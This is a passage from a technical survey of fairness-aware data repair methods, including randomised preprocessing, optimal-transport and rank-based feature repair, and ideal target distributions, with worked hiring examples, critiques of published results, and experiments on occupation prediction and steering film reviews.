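The table is more useful for diagnosing the model, which was the purpose of *On the Direction of Discrimination*. That paper calculates a single small step towards equality for 5,278 people in the COMPAS data. The model did not use race, yet its average predicted risk was 54.3% for Black defendants and 43.8% for white ones. The step reduced the weight of young Black men with more than three prior offences and a felony charge by the largest proportion. It most increased the weight of Black women over 45 with no prior offences and a misdemeanour charge. The weights varied with the number of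 prior offences but hardly at all with time in jail. A court that had bought the model could use this to ask the vendor why prior offences count for so much.

### Randomised treatment

Because the edits are random, two women with identical records can get different decisions, and so can one woman who applies twice. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) points out that this violates an intuitive notion of fairness. The randomness also gives people a reason to reapply. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) describes a loan applicant who asks the bank to rerun a randomised model until it approves the loan. In the example above, a job changer has a one-in-three chance of a favourable record on each attempt, and so a 70% chance of at least one favourable record in three attempts. If enough women reapply, the false positive rate falls well below the level the lender intended.

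The lender can prevent this by storing each person's first result. Setting the program's random seed also makes a run repeatable. Narla found that ThresholdOptimizer, which sometimes chooses between two thresholds at random, gave different outputs on identical runs until he set its seed. But neither measure gives the lender a reason it could offer the woman whose record the program left unchanged.

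*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) raises further objections to methods that randomise decisions about the better-served group. These methods discard information the decision-maker already has, impose errors on people at random rather than on those whose cases are most uncertain, and make one group worse off without helping the other.

Randomly editing the worse-served group's records also wastes information, as the fall in AUROC on Adult shows, and leaves the outcome to luck. It can still help that group. In the loan example, ten women who would repay are no longer predicted to default, but neither are ten who would default. Noriega-Campero and colleagues recommend collecting more information about the people who are hardest to classify, which led to substantially fewer errors than randomising in their tests. But a bought-in model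 may be unable to use the extra information, because it accepts only the columns it was built for.

Randomising can still be worthwhile. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which the only non-random classifiers that satisfy demographic parity give everyone the same answer and are wrong half the time. In the same example, a randomised classifier satisfies parity and is wrong only 37.5% of the time.

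### Group labels at the point of use

The preprocessor edits only the target group's records, so it needs every applicant's group label each time it runs. Wang, Ustun and Calmon acknowledge this limitation, which ThresholdOptimizer shares. Some organisations don't collect such labels, and others aren't allowed to use them in decisions. *On the Direction of Discrimination* assumes that the model does not use the sensitive attribute, because using it would break legal constraints in areas such as hiring and credit scoring. But a preprocessor that edits a record because the applicant is a woman uses her sex in the decision even if the model never receives it, and a court could reasonably treat the preprocessor and the model as a single program.

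Xian and colleagues prompt a closed language model to estimate both the outcome and the person's group, so no one has to supply group labels at the point of use. For an income task, one prompt asks for the person's race on the assumption that they earn more than $50,000. A small classifier then learns to turn these estimates into decisions that meet the chosen fairness measure. The developer needs true group labels only to train that classifier. The method gave good combinations of accuracy and fairness on five datasets. But the system guesses the race or sex of everyone it assesses, and some applicants may dislike that more than being asked.

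## Learning a repair on a small sample and applying it to new records

The transport table of Wang, Ustun and Calmon has no entry for an exact age, income or test score that nobody in the sample had. An organisation may know people's sex or race for only a small sample, but hold a far larger archive and receive new records daily. It then needs to learn a repair from the sample that it can apply to everyone else.

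### Repair by rank

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed moving both groups to a common middle distribution. The program finds each person's rank within their own group, then gives them the value at that rank in the middle distribution:

x′ = F_A⁻¹(F_s(x))

F_s(x) is the share of group *s* with a value of *x* or less, and F_A⁻¹ gives the value at that share in the middle distribution A. With two groups, each value in A is halfway between the two groups' values at the same rank.

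In an imaginary example from Feldman and colleagues, women's test scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, while men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. The middle distribution has a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so each gets a repaired score of 625.

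The repair keeps the order of the feature's values within each group and doesn't change the labels. Afterwards the feature has the same distribution in both groups, so any model that uses only this feature satisfies demographic parity, though it may not satisfy equal opportunity. The disparate impact remover that Oldfield and colleagues benchmarked implements this method.

To preserve more information, a user can move each value only part of the way. But del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) show in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* that this can achieve very little. If all women score between 40 and 41 and all men between 61 and 62, moving everyone 95% of the way to the middle still leaves a gap, so a model can tell the groups apart perfectly. They instead propose fully repairing a random share of the records and leaving the rest unchanged.

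### The optimal transport version

Ranks exist only for one feature at a time. Del Barrio and colleagues extend the method to several features by using optimal transport. Their middle distribution, the *Wasserstein barycentre*, is the distribution ν that minimises

π₀ W²(μ₀, ν) + π₁ W²(μ₁, ν)

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the two groups' distributions, π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of the population, and W² is the smallest average squared distance that a transport plan can move people between two distributions. They prove that the accuracy lost to the repair is at most a constant times the square root of this sum, provided that the chance of a positive label changes gradually with the features, which is a reason to choose a target close to both groups. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, still lists barycentre repair among methods for correcting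 data before training.

Suppose two women score 4 and 10 on a test, and three men score 8, 14 and 20. Each woman represents half of her group and each man a third of his, so the program can't pair them one to one. The optimal plan matches two-thirds of the first woman with the first man and one-third with the second man, and it matches one-third of the second woman with the second man and two-thirds with the third. For simplicity, the groups count equally here, so each match is represented by the midpoint of its two scores. The program can either average a person's midpoints or split the person between them.

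| | Original score | Averaged | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 4 | 7 | 6 (two-thirds), 9 (one-third) |
| Second woman | 10 | 14 | 12 (one-third), 15 (two-thirds) |
| First man | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Second man | 14 | 10.5 | 9 (half), 12 (half) |
| Third man | 20 | 15 | 15 |

Averaging gives each person a single new score, but the groups still differ. A cut-off of 10 selects one of the two women and two of the three men. With splitting, the same cut-off selects exactly half of each group.

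Del Barrio and colleagues compared averaging and splitting on five numerical columns of the Adult dataset. Before repair, logistic regression gave women positive predictions at 50% of the rate for men. Averaging raised this ratio to 94% and increased the model's error from 20.6% to 21.8%. Splitting raised the ratio to 100% and the error to 20.8%. However, they computed the repair on the same 2,500 test records that they then scored, so splitting was bound to produce parity, and the result is not evidence of how the repair would perform on new records.

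Suppose a third woman applies and scores 7. The plan covers only scores of 4 and 10, so it is undefined for her. The program could compute a new plan for all six people, which would pair the women and men one to one and give her 10.5. But this would also change the other women's repaired scores from 7 to 6 and from 14 to 15, and the employer may already have used the old scores. Recomputing is also slow, since its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of records.

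### A grid and two random draws

Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, solve this by computing the plan for distributions instead of individual people. They start from a small design sample with known group labels, and divide it by an attribute that may legitimately affect the features, such as having a college education. The repair makes features independent of sex among people with the same education, and deliberately leaves any difference in education itself. For each education level and each feature, the program then takes four steps:

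1. Lay out a grid of evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the sample.
2. Estimate a smooth distribution over the grid for each sex, by spreading every observed value over nearby grid points in the shape of a bell curve.
3. Find the barycentre halfway between the two distributions.
4. Compute one transport plan from the women's distribution to the barycentre and another from the men's.

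A new value usually falls between two grid points, so the program picks one of them at random, with the nearer point more likely. The plan may send people at that point to several destinations, in which case the program picks one at random in the plan's proportions. On average, this has the same effect as splitting the record, but it leaves one record per person.

For example, suppose a woman works 37 hours a week and a coarse grid has points at 30, 40 and 50. The first draw picks 40 with a probability of 70% and 30 otherwise. If the women's plan keeps three-quarters of those at 40 there and moves the rest to 50, and keeps half of those at 30 there and moves the rest to 40, her repaired record shows 30 hours with a probability of 15%, 40 with 67.5% and 50 with 17.5%.

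The amount of computation needed to find a plan depends on the size of the grid, not the size of the archive. Because repairs are drawn at random, two identical records can receive different ones, as with the preprocessor of Wang, Ustun and Calmon. Langbridge and colleagues point out that a finer grid brings the plan closer to a fixed rule, which would treat similar people more alike.

### Results on new records

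Langbridge and colleagues measure how much a feature still depends on group. They take the KL divergence between the two groups' distributions in each direction, average the two, and then average across education levels. Zero means the feature has the same distribution in both groups at every education level.

Their simulation used 500 records to design the repair and 5,000 as the archive. Each record had two features, and the grid had 50 points. The table gives the first feature's average dependence over 200 runs. "Point-by-point" is del Barrio and colleagues' averaging method.

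| Repair | Design sample | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.49 | 6.28 |
| Point-by-point | 0.007 | Not possible |
| Grid | 0.09 | 0.39 |

On the design sample, both methods removed about 99% of the dependence, though the grid method left more than the point-by-point method. On the archive, the grid method removed 94%. Using more than 30 grid points brought no further benefit, and performance had levelled off by about 500 design records, which included only about 25 people from the smallest subgroup.

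The proportions are more reliable than the absolute figures. Langbridge and colleagues drew the groups from normal distributions whose means were one standard deviation apart, for which the exact dependence is 0.5, not 6 or 7. The difference may arise because estimates of KL divergence from samples can become very large where one group has almost no records.

On the Adult dataset, the repair covered age and weekly working hours. It was designed on 10,000 records and applied to another 35,222, using a grid of 250 points.

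| Repair | Age, design sample | Hours, design sample | Age, archive | Hours, archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.108 | 2.700 | 0.546 | 1.311 |
| Point-by-point | 0.195 | 2.126 | Not possible | Not possible |
| Grid | 0.339 | 0.532 | 0.310 | 0.367 |

The archive's dependence fell by 72% for hours but only 43% for age, much less than in the simulation. The design sample was not very small, at 22% of the records. Langbridge and colleagues suggest that the population was not stable, because the unrepaired archive showed half as much dependence as the design sample. But Adult comes from a single survey, and the smaller sample also showed more dependence in the simulation, where the population was the same by construction, so sampling error may account for part of the difference.

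They did not train a model on the repaired records, so these results don't show how much accuracy the repair would cost.

### When the assumptions fail

The repair assumes that new records come from the same population as the design sample. Suppose men average 70 on a test and women 60, with the same spread. The repair takes 5 points from every man and adds 5 to every woman. If better recruitment later raises the women's average to 66, the same repair gives women an average of 71 and men 65. This turns a 4-point gap in the men's favour into a 6-point gap in the women's, so the employer would do better not to use the repair. An organisation that changes how it collects data therefore has to learn the repair again. The method also assumes that new values lie within the range of the design sample, but an archive can contain more extreme values.

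Every archive record also needs a group label, because the program uses a different plan for each group. Langbridge and colleagues accept that archives usually lack such labels and assume that someone can estimate them accurately. A wrong label can move a score in the wrong direction. In the example above, a man with 70 points who is mislabeled as a woman would get 75 instead of 65.

Organisations can't always ask people which group they belong to. Zhou and Mareček (2023), in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, note that US rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex, except where necessary for purposes such as testing compliance with fair lending rules. They design a single map that applies to everyone and doesn't require knowing any individual's group. It relies on each group's distribution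 in the wider population, which might come from a census, and assumes that the organisation's records are an unbiased sample of that population. The method therefore still needs group data at the population level, which isn't always available. France, for example, does not collect race or ethnicity even in its census.

Repairing features one at a time can also fail because two groups can match on every feature and still differ in how the features combine. Suppose half the men are young and work short hours, and the other half are older and work long hours. Half the women are young and work long hours, and the other half are older and work short hours. Age and hours each have the same distribution for both sexes, so the repair changes nothing, but anyone who knows both a person's age and hours can tell their sex with certainty.

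Repairing features jointly can remove disparities that remain when they are repaired separately. In del Barrio and colleagues' experiment on Adult, repairing the five columns separately left women's positive rate at 94% of men's under logistic regression, with an error of 21.3%. Joint repair with splitting achieved parity, with an error of 20.8%. But a joint grid grows exponentially with the number of features. With 50 points per feature, five features would need 50⁵, or about 312 million points.

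### Small subgroups and data damage

A random sample may contain too few people from a small subgroup to estimate its distribution well. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair Using Optimal Transport* (Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten, 2024), collects labelled records for each subgroup until one more record barely changes the estimate, as measured by KL divergence. The number of records depends on how hard the subgroup's distribution is to learn, not on how common the subgroup is. The paper also replaces the evenly spaced grid with points midway between neighbouring observations. In simulations, the repair remained reliable when one of the two education groups made up only 2.5% of the population.

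The follow-up also measures what the repair destroys. Giving everyone the same value would make the groups identical, but it would leave nothing to predict from. Langbridge and colleagues define *data damage* as the KL divergence from each subgroup's original distribution F to its repaired distribution F′, averaged over subgroups in proportion to their size:

D = Σ P(u, s) KL(F_{u,s} ‖ F′_{u,s})

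Here *u* is the education level and *s* is the sex. The table compares the methods on both measures in a simulation with uneven subgroups. Each cell gives the logarithm of the share of dependence that remained (lower is fairer), followed by the damage.

| Method | Design sample | New records |
|---|---|---|
| Point-by-point | −8.4; 0.39 | Not possible |
| Original grid | −4.5; 0.31 | −4.2; 0.33 |
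| Follow-up method | −13.6; 0.40 | −5.4; 0.43 |

On new records, the follow-up method left less dependence than the original grid (about 0.5% compared with 1.5%, if the logarithms are natural) but did about a third more damage.

The damage measure compares distributions and does not track changes to each person's score, so shuffling the women's scores at random among the women would count as zero damage. Calmon and colleagues' limit on distortion guards against such swaps.

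On new records from Adult, the follow-up method removed 86% of the dependence for age, 79% for capital gains and 70% for capital losses. The point-by-point method tripled the dependence for capital losses on its own design sample. This increase is less serious than it sounds because the dependence was very small to begin with, which makes the ratio unstable. The earlier paper had left out both capital columns because men's and women's distributions were already nearly identical.

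### A smooth rule instead of random draws

*A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data* (De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo, 2025) keeps the point-by-point repair and extends it to the values in between. For a single feature, the rule never reverses the order of two people in the same group. For several features, it uses a generalisation of this property. The first step gives each new record the repaired value of one of the known records. In the five-person example, where averaging moved the women's scores from 4 and 10 to 7 and 14, a new woman who scored 5 would get 7 and one who scored 9 would get 14. A second step replaces the jump from 7 to 14 with a continuous rise. Identical records in the same group always get the same result.

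The rule is also faster than recomputing the transport plan. For 80 new records added to a simulated sample of 400, it took 0.17 seconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for recomputing. The rule still requires knowing each person's group, and the population must remain stable.

De-Diego and colleagues tested the method on the German Credit data, comparing people aged 25 or under with older people. The table shows the younger group's positive rate divided by the older group's, followed by accuracy. The hybrid version smooths the rule only where records are sparse.

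| Model | No repair | First step only | Smoothed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.75; 72.1% | 0.74; 72.9% | 0.79; 72.4% | 0.78; 72.5% |
| Decision tree | 0.89; 71.6% | 0.89; 72.2% | 0.79; 72.4% | 0.88; 72.2% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.78; 75.7% | 0.81; 74.7% | 0.93; 73.7% | 0.84; 74.0% |

Smoothing brought gradient boosting much closer to parity but moved the decision tree further away. Most of the other changes were smaller than the variation between the ten test splits, where the ratio's standard deviation was typically about 0.1. De-Diego and colleagues repaired only one column, the amount of credit, so the models could still pick up differences between the age groups from all the other columns.

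## Finding the nearest distribution on which the most accurate classifier is fair

The transport repairs lead towards demographic parity rather than equal opportunity because they ignore which people are suitable. Sharma and colleagues instead work out what conditions a distribution must meet for the most accurate classifier on it to be fair, then search for the nearest such distribution to use as their target.

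The guarantee is exact, but it applies to people drawn from the target distribution, whereas an organisation has to assess people drawn from the real one. A simple hiring example shows how much this difference matters.

### Fairness at every cost

On an ideal distribution, the best classifier must be exactly fair however the user weights different errors. This must hold for every weighting because the person who prepares the data may not know what a later user will want from the model.

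Suppose an employer gives applicants a test. Half the applicants are women, and half of each sex is suitable for the job. Unsuitable people of either sex average 0 on the test, suitable men average 2, and suitable women average 1. Scores in each of these four groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The test therefore separates suitable from unsuitable people better among men than among women.

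If both kinds of error cost the same, the best pass mark is halfway between the two averages, at 1 for men and 0.5 for women. This corresponds to a 50% probability of being suitable, and other costs require a different probability:

| Probability required | Men's TPR | Women's TPR | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.9% | 94.5% | −0.6 |
| 50% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 |
| 75% | 67.4% | 27.5% | 39.9 |

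An employer who doesn't want to lose good applicants might use the 25% threshold and see almost no gap. At about 27% the gap disappears. The distribution still isn't ideal, because a more cautious employer with the same data would miss most of the suitable women.

The definition covers only the best classifier. Sharma and colleagues cite an earlier impossibility result, which shows that the groups' distributions would have to be nearly identical for every classifier to be fair on every task. Restricting the requirement to the best classifier for one task allows the groups to differ, but it provides no guarantee about weaker models.

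The classifier must also use a separate pass mark for each group, which many employers can't do.

### The conditions for normal distributions

Nobody can check every possible cost one at a time. For normal distributions, however, Sharma and colleagues reduce the definition to three quantities. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the suitable people in a group, and μ₀ and σ₀ those of the unsuitable people. With one feature and two groups, the distribution is ideal for equal opportunity if and only if the groups have the same

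- scaled difference in means, (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ₁
- ratio of standard deviations, σ₁/σ₀
- base rate

The proof writes each suitable person's score as μ₁ + rσ₁, where *r* is the number of standard deviations above the mean. The person's probability of being suitable, given the score, then depends only on *r* and the three quantities. If these match, the probabilities are spread in the same way among suitable women as among suitable men, so any threshold picks the same share of each. The argument also works for unsuitable people, which means that the conditions deliver demographic parity and equal false positive rates as well. (Strictly, the scaled differences need to match only in size. A classifier that knows an applicant's sex can make equally good use of a test on which suitable women score lower than unsuitable ones.)

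In the hiring example, men and women already have the same ratio of standard deviations and the same base rate. The only condition that fails is the one on the scaled difference, which is 2 for men and 1 for women.

The groups can have different score distributions and still meet the conditions. If unsuitable women averaged 10 on the test and suitable women 14, with a standard deviation of 2, the scaled difference would be 2, the same as for men. The best classifier would then use a pass mark of 12 for women and 1 for men, and correctly classify 84% of the suitable people in each group.

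Base rates matter because a good classifier sets a higher pass mark when suitable people are rare. Suppose the test worked as well for women as for men, with averages of 0 and 2, but only 30% of the women were suitable. The best pass mark for women would rise from 1 to 1.42, and their true positive rate would be 72%, 12 points below men's. Sharma and colleagues equalize the base rates by reweighing, so their method is subject to the dispute over whether the true rates are equal.

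With several features, covariance matrices replace standard deviations, and similar conditions are sufficient, though not always necessary, for equal opportunity at equal costs. The one-feature conditions also apply to log-normal data, whose logarithms follow a normal distribution.

### Solving for the nearest ideal distribution

Sharma and colleagues measure distance by the KL divergence of the new distribution from the real one. With one normally distributed feature, it is

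KL = Σ q [ (μ̃ − μ)²/(2σ²) + (σ̃² − σ²)/(2σ²) + log(σ/σ̃) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of group and label, *q* is each subgroup's share of the population, and tildes mark the new means and standard deviations. The program minimises this quantity subject to the conditions above, leaving the size of each subgroup unchanged.

The easier version changes only the disadvantaged group, and Sharma and colleagues call it affirmative action. The conditions require the women's standard deviations to be γ times the men's, for some γ, and the difference between the women's two means to be γ times the difference between the men's. For any given γ, finding the best means is a simple quadratic problem. Substituting those means into the formula leaves a convex function of γ alone, and the best γ is the positive root of a quadratic equation.

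In the example, the women's new standard deviation is γ and their means must be 2γ apart. By symmetry the means stay centred on 0.5, at 0.5 − γ and 0.5 + γ, which gives

KL = ½ [ (γ − ½)²/2 + (γ² − 1)/2 − log γ ]

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2γ² − γ/2 − 1 = 0, so γ is about 0.843. At this value, unsuitable women average −0.34, suitable women average 1.34, and the KL divergence is about 0.042.

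The other version may change all four subgroups. The problem is then no longer convex, and Sharma and colleagues search over a fine grid of values of γ. They also compare both versions with *mean matching*, which moves the disadvantaged group until its overall average equals the other group's. Applied to the hiring example, the methods give these results:

| Distribution | Men: means; SD | Women: means; SD | Men's TPR | Women's TPR | KL |
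|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 2; 1 | 0, 1; 1 | 84% | 69% | 0 |
| Ideal, women changed | 0, 2; 1 | −0.34, 1.34; 0.84 | 84% | 84% | 0.042 |
| Ideal, both changed | 0.18, 1.82; 1.07 | −0.21, 1.21; 0.92 | 78% | 78% | 0.024 |
| Means matched | 0, 2; 1 | 0.5, 1.5; 1 | 84% | 69% | 0.063 |

Mean matching moves furthest from the original data. It also doesn't improve equal opportunity, because adding half a point to every woman's score doesn't help distinguish suitable women from unsuitable ones.

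Changing both groups gives the nearest ideal distribution, but partly by making suitable men harder to recognise. An employer is unlikely to want a worse test for men, but the KL divergence does not measure whether a change makes the test worse. The affirmative version avoids this problem only if the user chooses the right group to change. If the user chose men instead, the program would make their scores less informative until their true positive rate fell to 69%.

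### Training on the ideal data

Each true positive rate in the table is for people who follow the corresponding distribution. The employer's real applicants still follow the original distribution, so the ideal data affects them only through the rule that a model learns from it.

In this example, a model trained on the ideal data would make the same decisions about real applicants as before, so the gap would still be 15 points. With equal base rates and equal spreads, the best pass mark is halfway between the two means. That is 0.5 for women and 1 for men in the original distribution and in both ideal ones.

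The result is less stark when suitable people are in the minority. If only 30% of each sex were suitable, the best pass mark for women would be 1.35 in the original data and 1.01 in the nearest ideal distribution that changes only women. A model trained on the ideal data would recognise 50% of the suitable women in the original data, up from 36%, and the gap would fall from 35 to 22 points. It would also pick 16% of the unsuitable women, up from 9%. This is an improvement by the standard of equal opportunity, but it comes from lowering the pass mark, which the employer could have done without computing an ideal distribution.

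Editing the real applicants' scores to match the target seems more promising. In the original, balanced example, the required rules are

- suitable women: new score = 0.50 + 0.843 × old score
- unsuitable women: new score = −0.34 + 0.843 × old score

A woman who scored 0.4 would get 0.84, a pass, if she is suitable and about 0 if she isn't. The employer can't apply these rules because it gives the test to find out which women are suitable.

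An edit based only on a woman's score and sex, without the true label, can't make suitable and unsuitable women easier to tell apart, even if it includes random draws. This follows from the data-processing inequality. Stretching the scores, for example, moves the averages further apart but increases the spread in proportion, so the scaled difference stays at 1. With half the women suitable, no such edit can raise the best classifier's accuracy for women above 69%.

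The employer could close the gap by lowering the women's pass mark to 0. It would then pick 84% of suitable women but also half of the unsuitable ones, and its accuracy for women would fall to 67%. An ideal distribution has no such trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

Reaching the ideal distribution without a trade-off requires new information about women. Suppose the spread in each subgroup of women came entirely from test errors that were independent from one test to the next. Averaging four tests would then halve the standard deviation and raise the scaled difference for women to 2. The new averages would form an ideal distribution with a KL divergence of 0.16 from the original. That is nearly four times the divergence of the nearest ideal distribution, but the employer could actually produce this one.

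A target of this kind is therefore most useful as a specification for new data. *An Optimal Criterion for Steering Data Distributions to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), an earlier workshop version, argues that anyone who collects or generates ideal data first needs a formal definition of ideal data. For the employer, the specification is that the women's assessment should separate suitable from unsuitable applicants by two standard deviations. The later paper suggests that the KL divergence could also measure how biased a dataset is. It leaves the problem of approaching an ideal distribution on a fixed budget to future work.

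### An earlier target based on Chernoff information

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020) had already proposed looking for ideal distributions in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*. They treat the available data as a biased version of a better pair of distributions, one for each label. They prove that ideal distributions always exist on which the most accurate classifier is also the fairest. When they measure that classifier's accuracy on the biased data, a trade-off appears, much as it did for Defrance and colleagues.

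The two papers differ in what they equalise. Dutta and colleagues use *Chernoff information*, a measure of how easy it is to tell two distributions P and Q apart:

C(P, Q) = −min log Σ P(x)ˢ Q(x)¹⁻ˢ, over all *s* from 0 to 1

Chernoff information is the rate at which the lowest possible error shrinks as independent observations accumulate. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, it is one-eighth of the squared difference between their means, with the difference measured in standard deviations. In the hiring example it is 0.5 for men and 0.125 for women, so women need four tests to match the accuracy of one test for men.

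According to Sharma and colleagues, the earlier program searches for the nearest distribution, again measured by KL divergence, on which the two groups have equal Chernoff information. They object that nobody knows an efficient way to solve it, and that equal Chernoff information doesn't translate easily into equal opportunity or demographic parity.

A pass-or-fail test shows why the second objection is right. Suppose half of each sex is suitable and the test has these pass rates:

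| | Suitable people who pass | Unsuitable people who pass | Error rate of best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90% | 40% | 25% |
| Women | 60% | 10% | 25% |

The best classifier picks everyone who passes. Chernoff information is the same for both sexes, because it treats the two labels symmetrically and the women's figures mirror the men's. The error rates are also equal, but the true positive rate is 90% for men and 60% for women, because most errors are wrongful picks among men and wrongful rejections among women.

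Sharma and colleagues give conditions that would rule out the equivalent case for normal distributions, but they assume that the data are normal or belong to another convenient family. They suggest transforming other data into such a family with a reversible map that leaves the best possible error unchanged, though they haven't tried this.

Dutta and colleagues also derive conditions under which collecting more data about people eases the real-world trade-off between fairness and accuracy. This fits the hiring example, where only further tests of women could improve both.

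Other researchers look for the ideal classifier instead of the ideal distribution. Sharma and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl. Blum and Stangl start with a distribution on which the best classifier is fair, then bias it by removing some records and mislabelling others. Under certain conditions, the most accurate fair classifier on the biased data is the best classifier on the original data. Sharma's doctoral thesis, *On Recovering Fair and Accurate Classifiers with Imperfect Distributions* (2026), extends this result to more general distributions.

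Blum and Stangl's result applies when the records are wrong but the real people follow the fair distribution, so a classifier that is fair on that distribution is also fair to those people. In the hiring example, the records are accurate but the test is less informative about women, and no fairness constraint can recover information that the test didn't capture.

### How much fairness carries over

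Sharma and colleagues offer a guarantee for real people in the form of two bounds. Take the best classifier on the ideal distribution and apply it to the original one. They state that

- its error rate differs between the two distributions by at most √(2 KL)
- its TPR gap on the original distribution is at most √(8 KL)

The idea is that a classifier fair on one distribution must be nearly fair on a very similar one. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions with a given KL divergence.

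For the hiring example, with a KL divergence of 0.042, the bounds allow the error rate to differ by up to 29 points and the TPR gap to reach 58 points. The actual figures are 7.5 and 15, so the bounds hold but are too loose to be much help. Once the KL divergence reaches 1/8, the bound on the TPR gap is 100 points, which no classifier can exceed anyway.

The distributions in their own simulations are further away than that. They simulated groups with normally distributed scores and computed the best classifier's error on each new distribution. Sharma reports the figures for two starting points, one with a large TPR gap and one with a large parity gap:

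| Distribution | Error | Parity gap (points) | TPR gap (points) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First original | 6% | 0 | 16 | – |
| Ideal, one group changed | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Ideal, both groups changed | 1% | 0 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Means matched | 7% | 0 | 18 | 0.25 |
| Second original | 6% | 16 | 0 | – |
| Ideal, one group changed | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Ideal, both groups changed | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
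| Means matched | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |

All four ideal distributions have a KL divergence above 1/8, so the bound does not limit the TPR gap for any of them. The remaining gaps of 1 and 3 points also indicate that the computed distributions are only approximately ideal, since an ideal one would have no gap.

The errors are near zero because suitable and unsuitable people barely overlap in the new distributions. A model could still make more mistakes about people drawn from the original distribution.

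In another simulation, the best classifier was already fair at equal costs. Sharma and colleagues expected their methods to leave this distribution unchanged, but the affirmative version changed it noticeably, and the version that changes both groups altered its variances. This is probably because a distribution can be fair at one set of costs without being ideal, as the 27% threshold in the hiring example illustrates, and the program corrects it for all other costs.

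A more serious problem is that the bound on the TPR gap is false when the disadvantaged group is small. Suppose women make up only 2% of the applicants in the hiring example, with everything else the same. The nearest ideal distribution for women is unchanged, but each subgroup counts towards the KL divergence in proportion to its size, so the divergence falls to 0.0017. The bound is then 12 points, while the actual gap is still 15.

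The argument wrongly applies a bound for the whole population to a rate within one subgroup. Suitable women are now 1% of all applicants, so their scores can change a lot while the overall distribution hardly changes. Applying Pinsker's inequality to suitable women alone fixes the error. If K is the KL divergence between their new and old score distributions, their true positive rate can differ by at most √(K/2) between the two. Here K is 0.085, so the gap is at most 21 points, whatever share of the applicants are women. If the men's distribution changes as well, the bound also includes the corresponding term for suitable men.

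The weighting by size also affects which distribution counts as nearest. When both groups may change, altering a small minority's distribution adds little to the overall KL divergence, so the program will change the minority's distribution much more than the majority's. A low overall KL divergence is weak evidence that a dataset is fair to its smallest groups, so the divergence is of limited use as a measure of bias.

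### Predicting occupations from biographies

Sharma and colleagues tested the method on the Bias in Bios dataset, using the Llama 2 vectors that Singh and colleagues had produced. They compared it with LEACE and MiMiC.

The two-label program doesn't apply directly to 28 occupations, so they adapted it in four steps:

1. Estimate the mean and variance of every coordinate for each combination of occupation and gender, treating the coordinates as uncorrelated.
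2. Choose the occupation with the smallest TPR gap as a reference, and take γ from the ratio of the two genders' standard deviations in that occupation.
3. Compute new means and variances for the other occupations that meet the conditions and stay as close as possible to the old ones.
4. For each combination of occupation and gender, find the multiplication and shift that turn the old mean and variance into the new ones.

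They used reweighing for the condition on base rates. This program changes the vectors of both men and women and holds the reference occupation fixed, although they label the method affirmative.

They report that the method reduced the TPR gap in every occupation, and that in many occupations its results were comparable to or better than those of LEACE and MiMiC. Accuracy was between 77% and 79% for all the methods. The pattern was the same whether or not they assumed equal numbers of men and women in each occupation when computing the new variances.

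It is hard to know how much weight to give this comparison, because the edit depends on the person's occupation, which the classifier is supposed to predict. The paper's appendix defines a separate map for each combination of occupation and gender, and the main text says only that the researchers applied the transformation to all the vectors. Neither explains how to choose the map for a test biography. The appendix refers readers to the code for details.

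If the experiment used the true occupations of the test biographies, the edit gave the classifier part of the answer, as using different rules for suitable and unsuitable women would in the hiring example. The comparison would then be unfair to LEACE and MiMiC, which don't need the occupation. The unchanged accuracy is some evidence against a large leak, though not conclusive, because a label-based edit that separated the occupations better would normally raise accuracy. A recruiter with a new biography would also need a rule that works without the true occupation.

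A second reason for caution is that Sharma and colleagues report no error bars, explaining that they had enough computing power for only a few runs. Differences between methods in a single occupation could therefore be due to chance, especially in rarer occupations. The assumption that the coordinates are uncorrelated is also strong, whereas MiMiC uses the full covariance matrix.

### Steering film reviews

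In the second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tried to make Llama 3 8B write more joyful film reviews. The two groups were film genres instead of people. An existing steering method worked better for comedies than for horror films, so they treated horror as the disadvantaged group.

They began with artificial reviews in a joyful and an angry tone for each genre, and recorded Llama's hidden vectors for them. For each genre they trained a linear classifier to tell joyful reviews from angry ones, and repeated this 50 times on random samples of 300. The 50 weight vectors gave them a normal distribution of steering vectors. To steer the model, they drew a vector *v* from this distribution and mixed it into the hidden vector *h* at each layer:

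h′ = 0.97h + 0.03v

They then instructed Llama to write angry ten-word reviews, so that the steering had to work against the prompt. Another language model, GPT-4.1, rated each review's joyfulness from 0 to 10.

To improve steering on the horror reviews, Sharma and colleagues used the affirmative program to compute an adjusted distribution of steering vectors. They drew a vector *ṽ* from it and replaced *v* with (1 − α)*v* + α*ṽ*, where α = 0 gives the ordinary method and α = 1 uses only the adjusted vector. Small to moderate values of α made the horror reviews more joyful, but larger values made the steering less effective. The researchers acknowledge that replacing *v* entirely with *ṽ* doesn't work.

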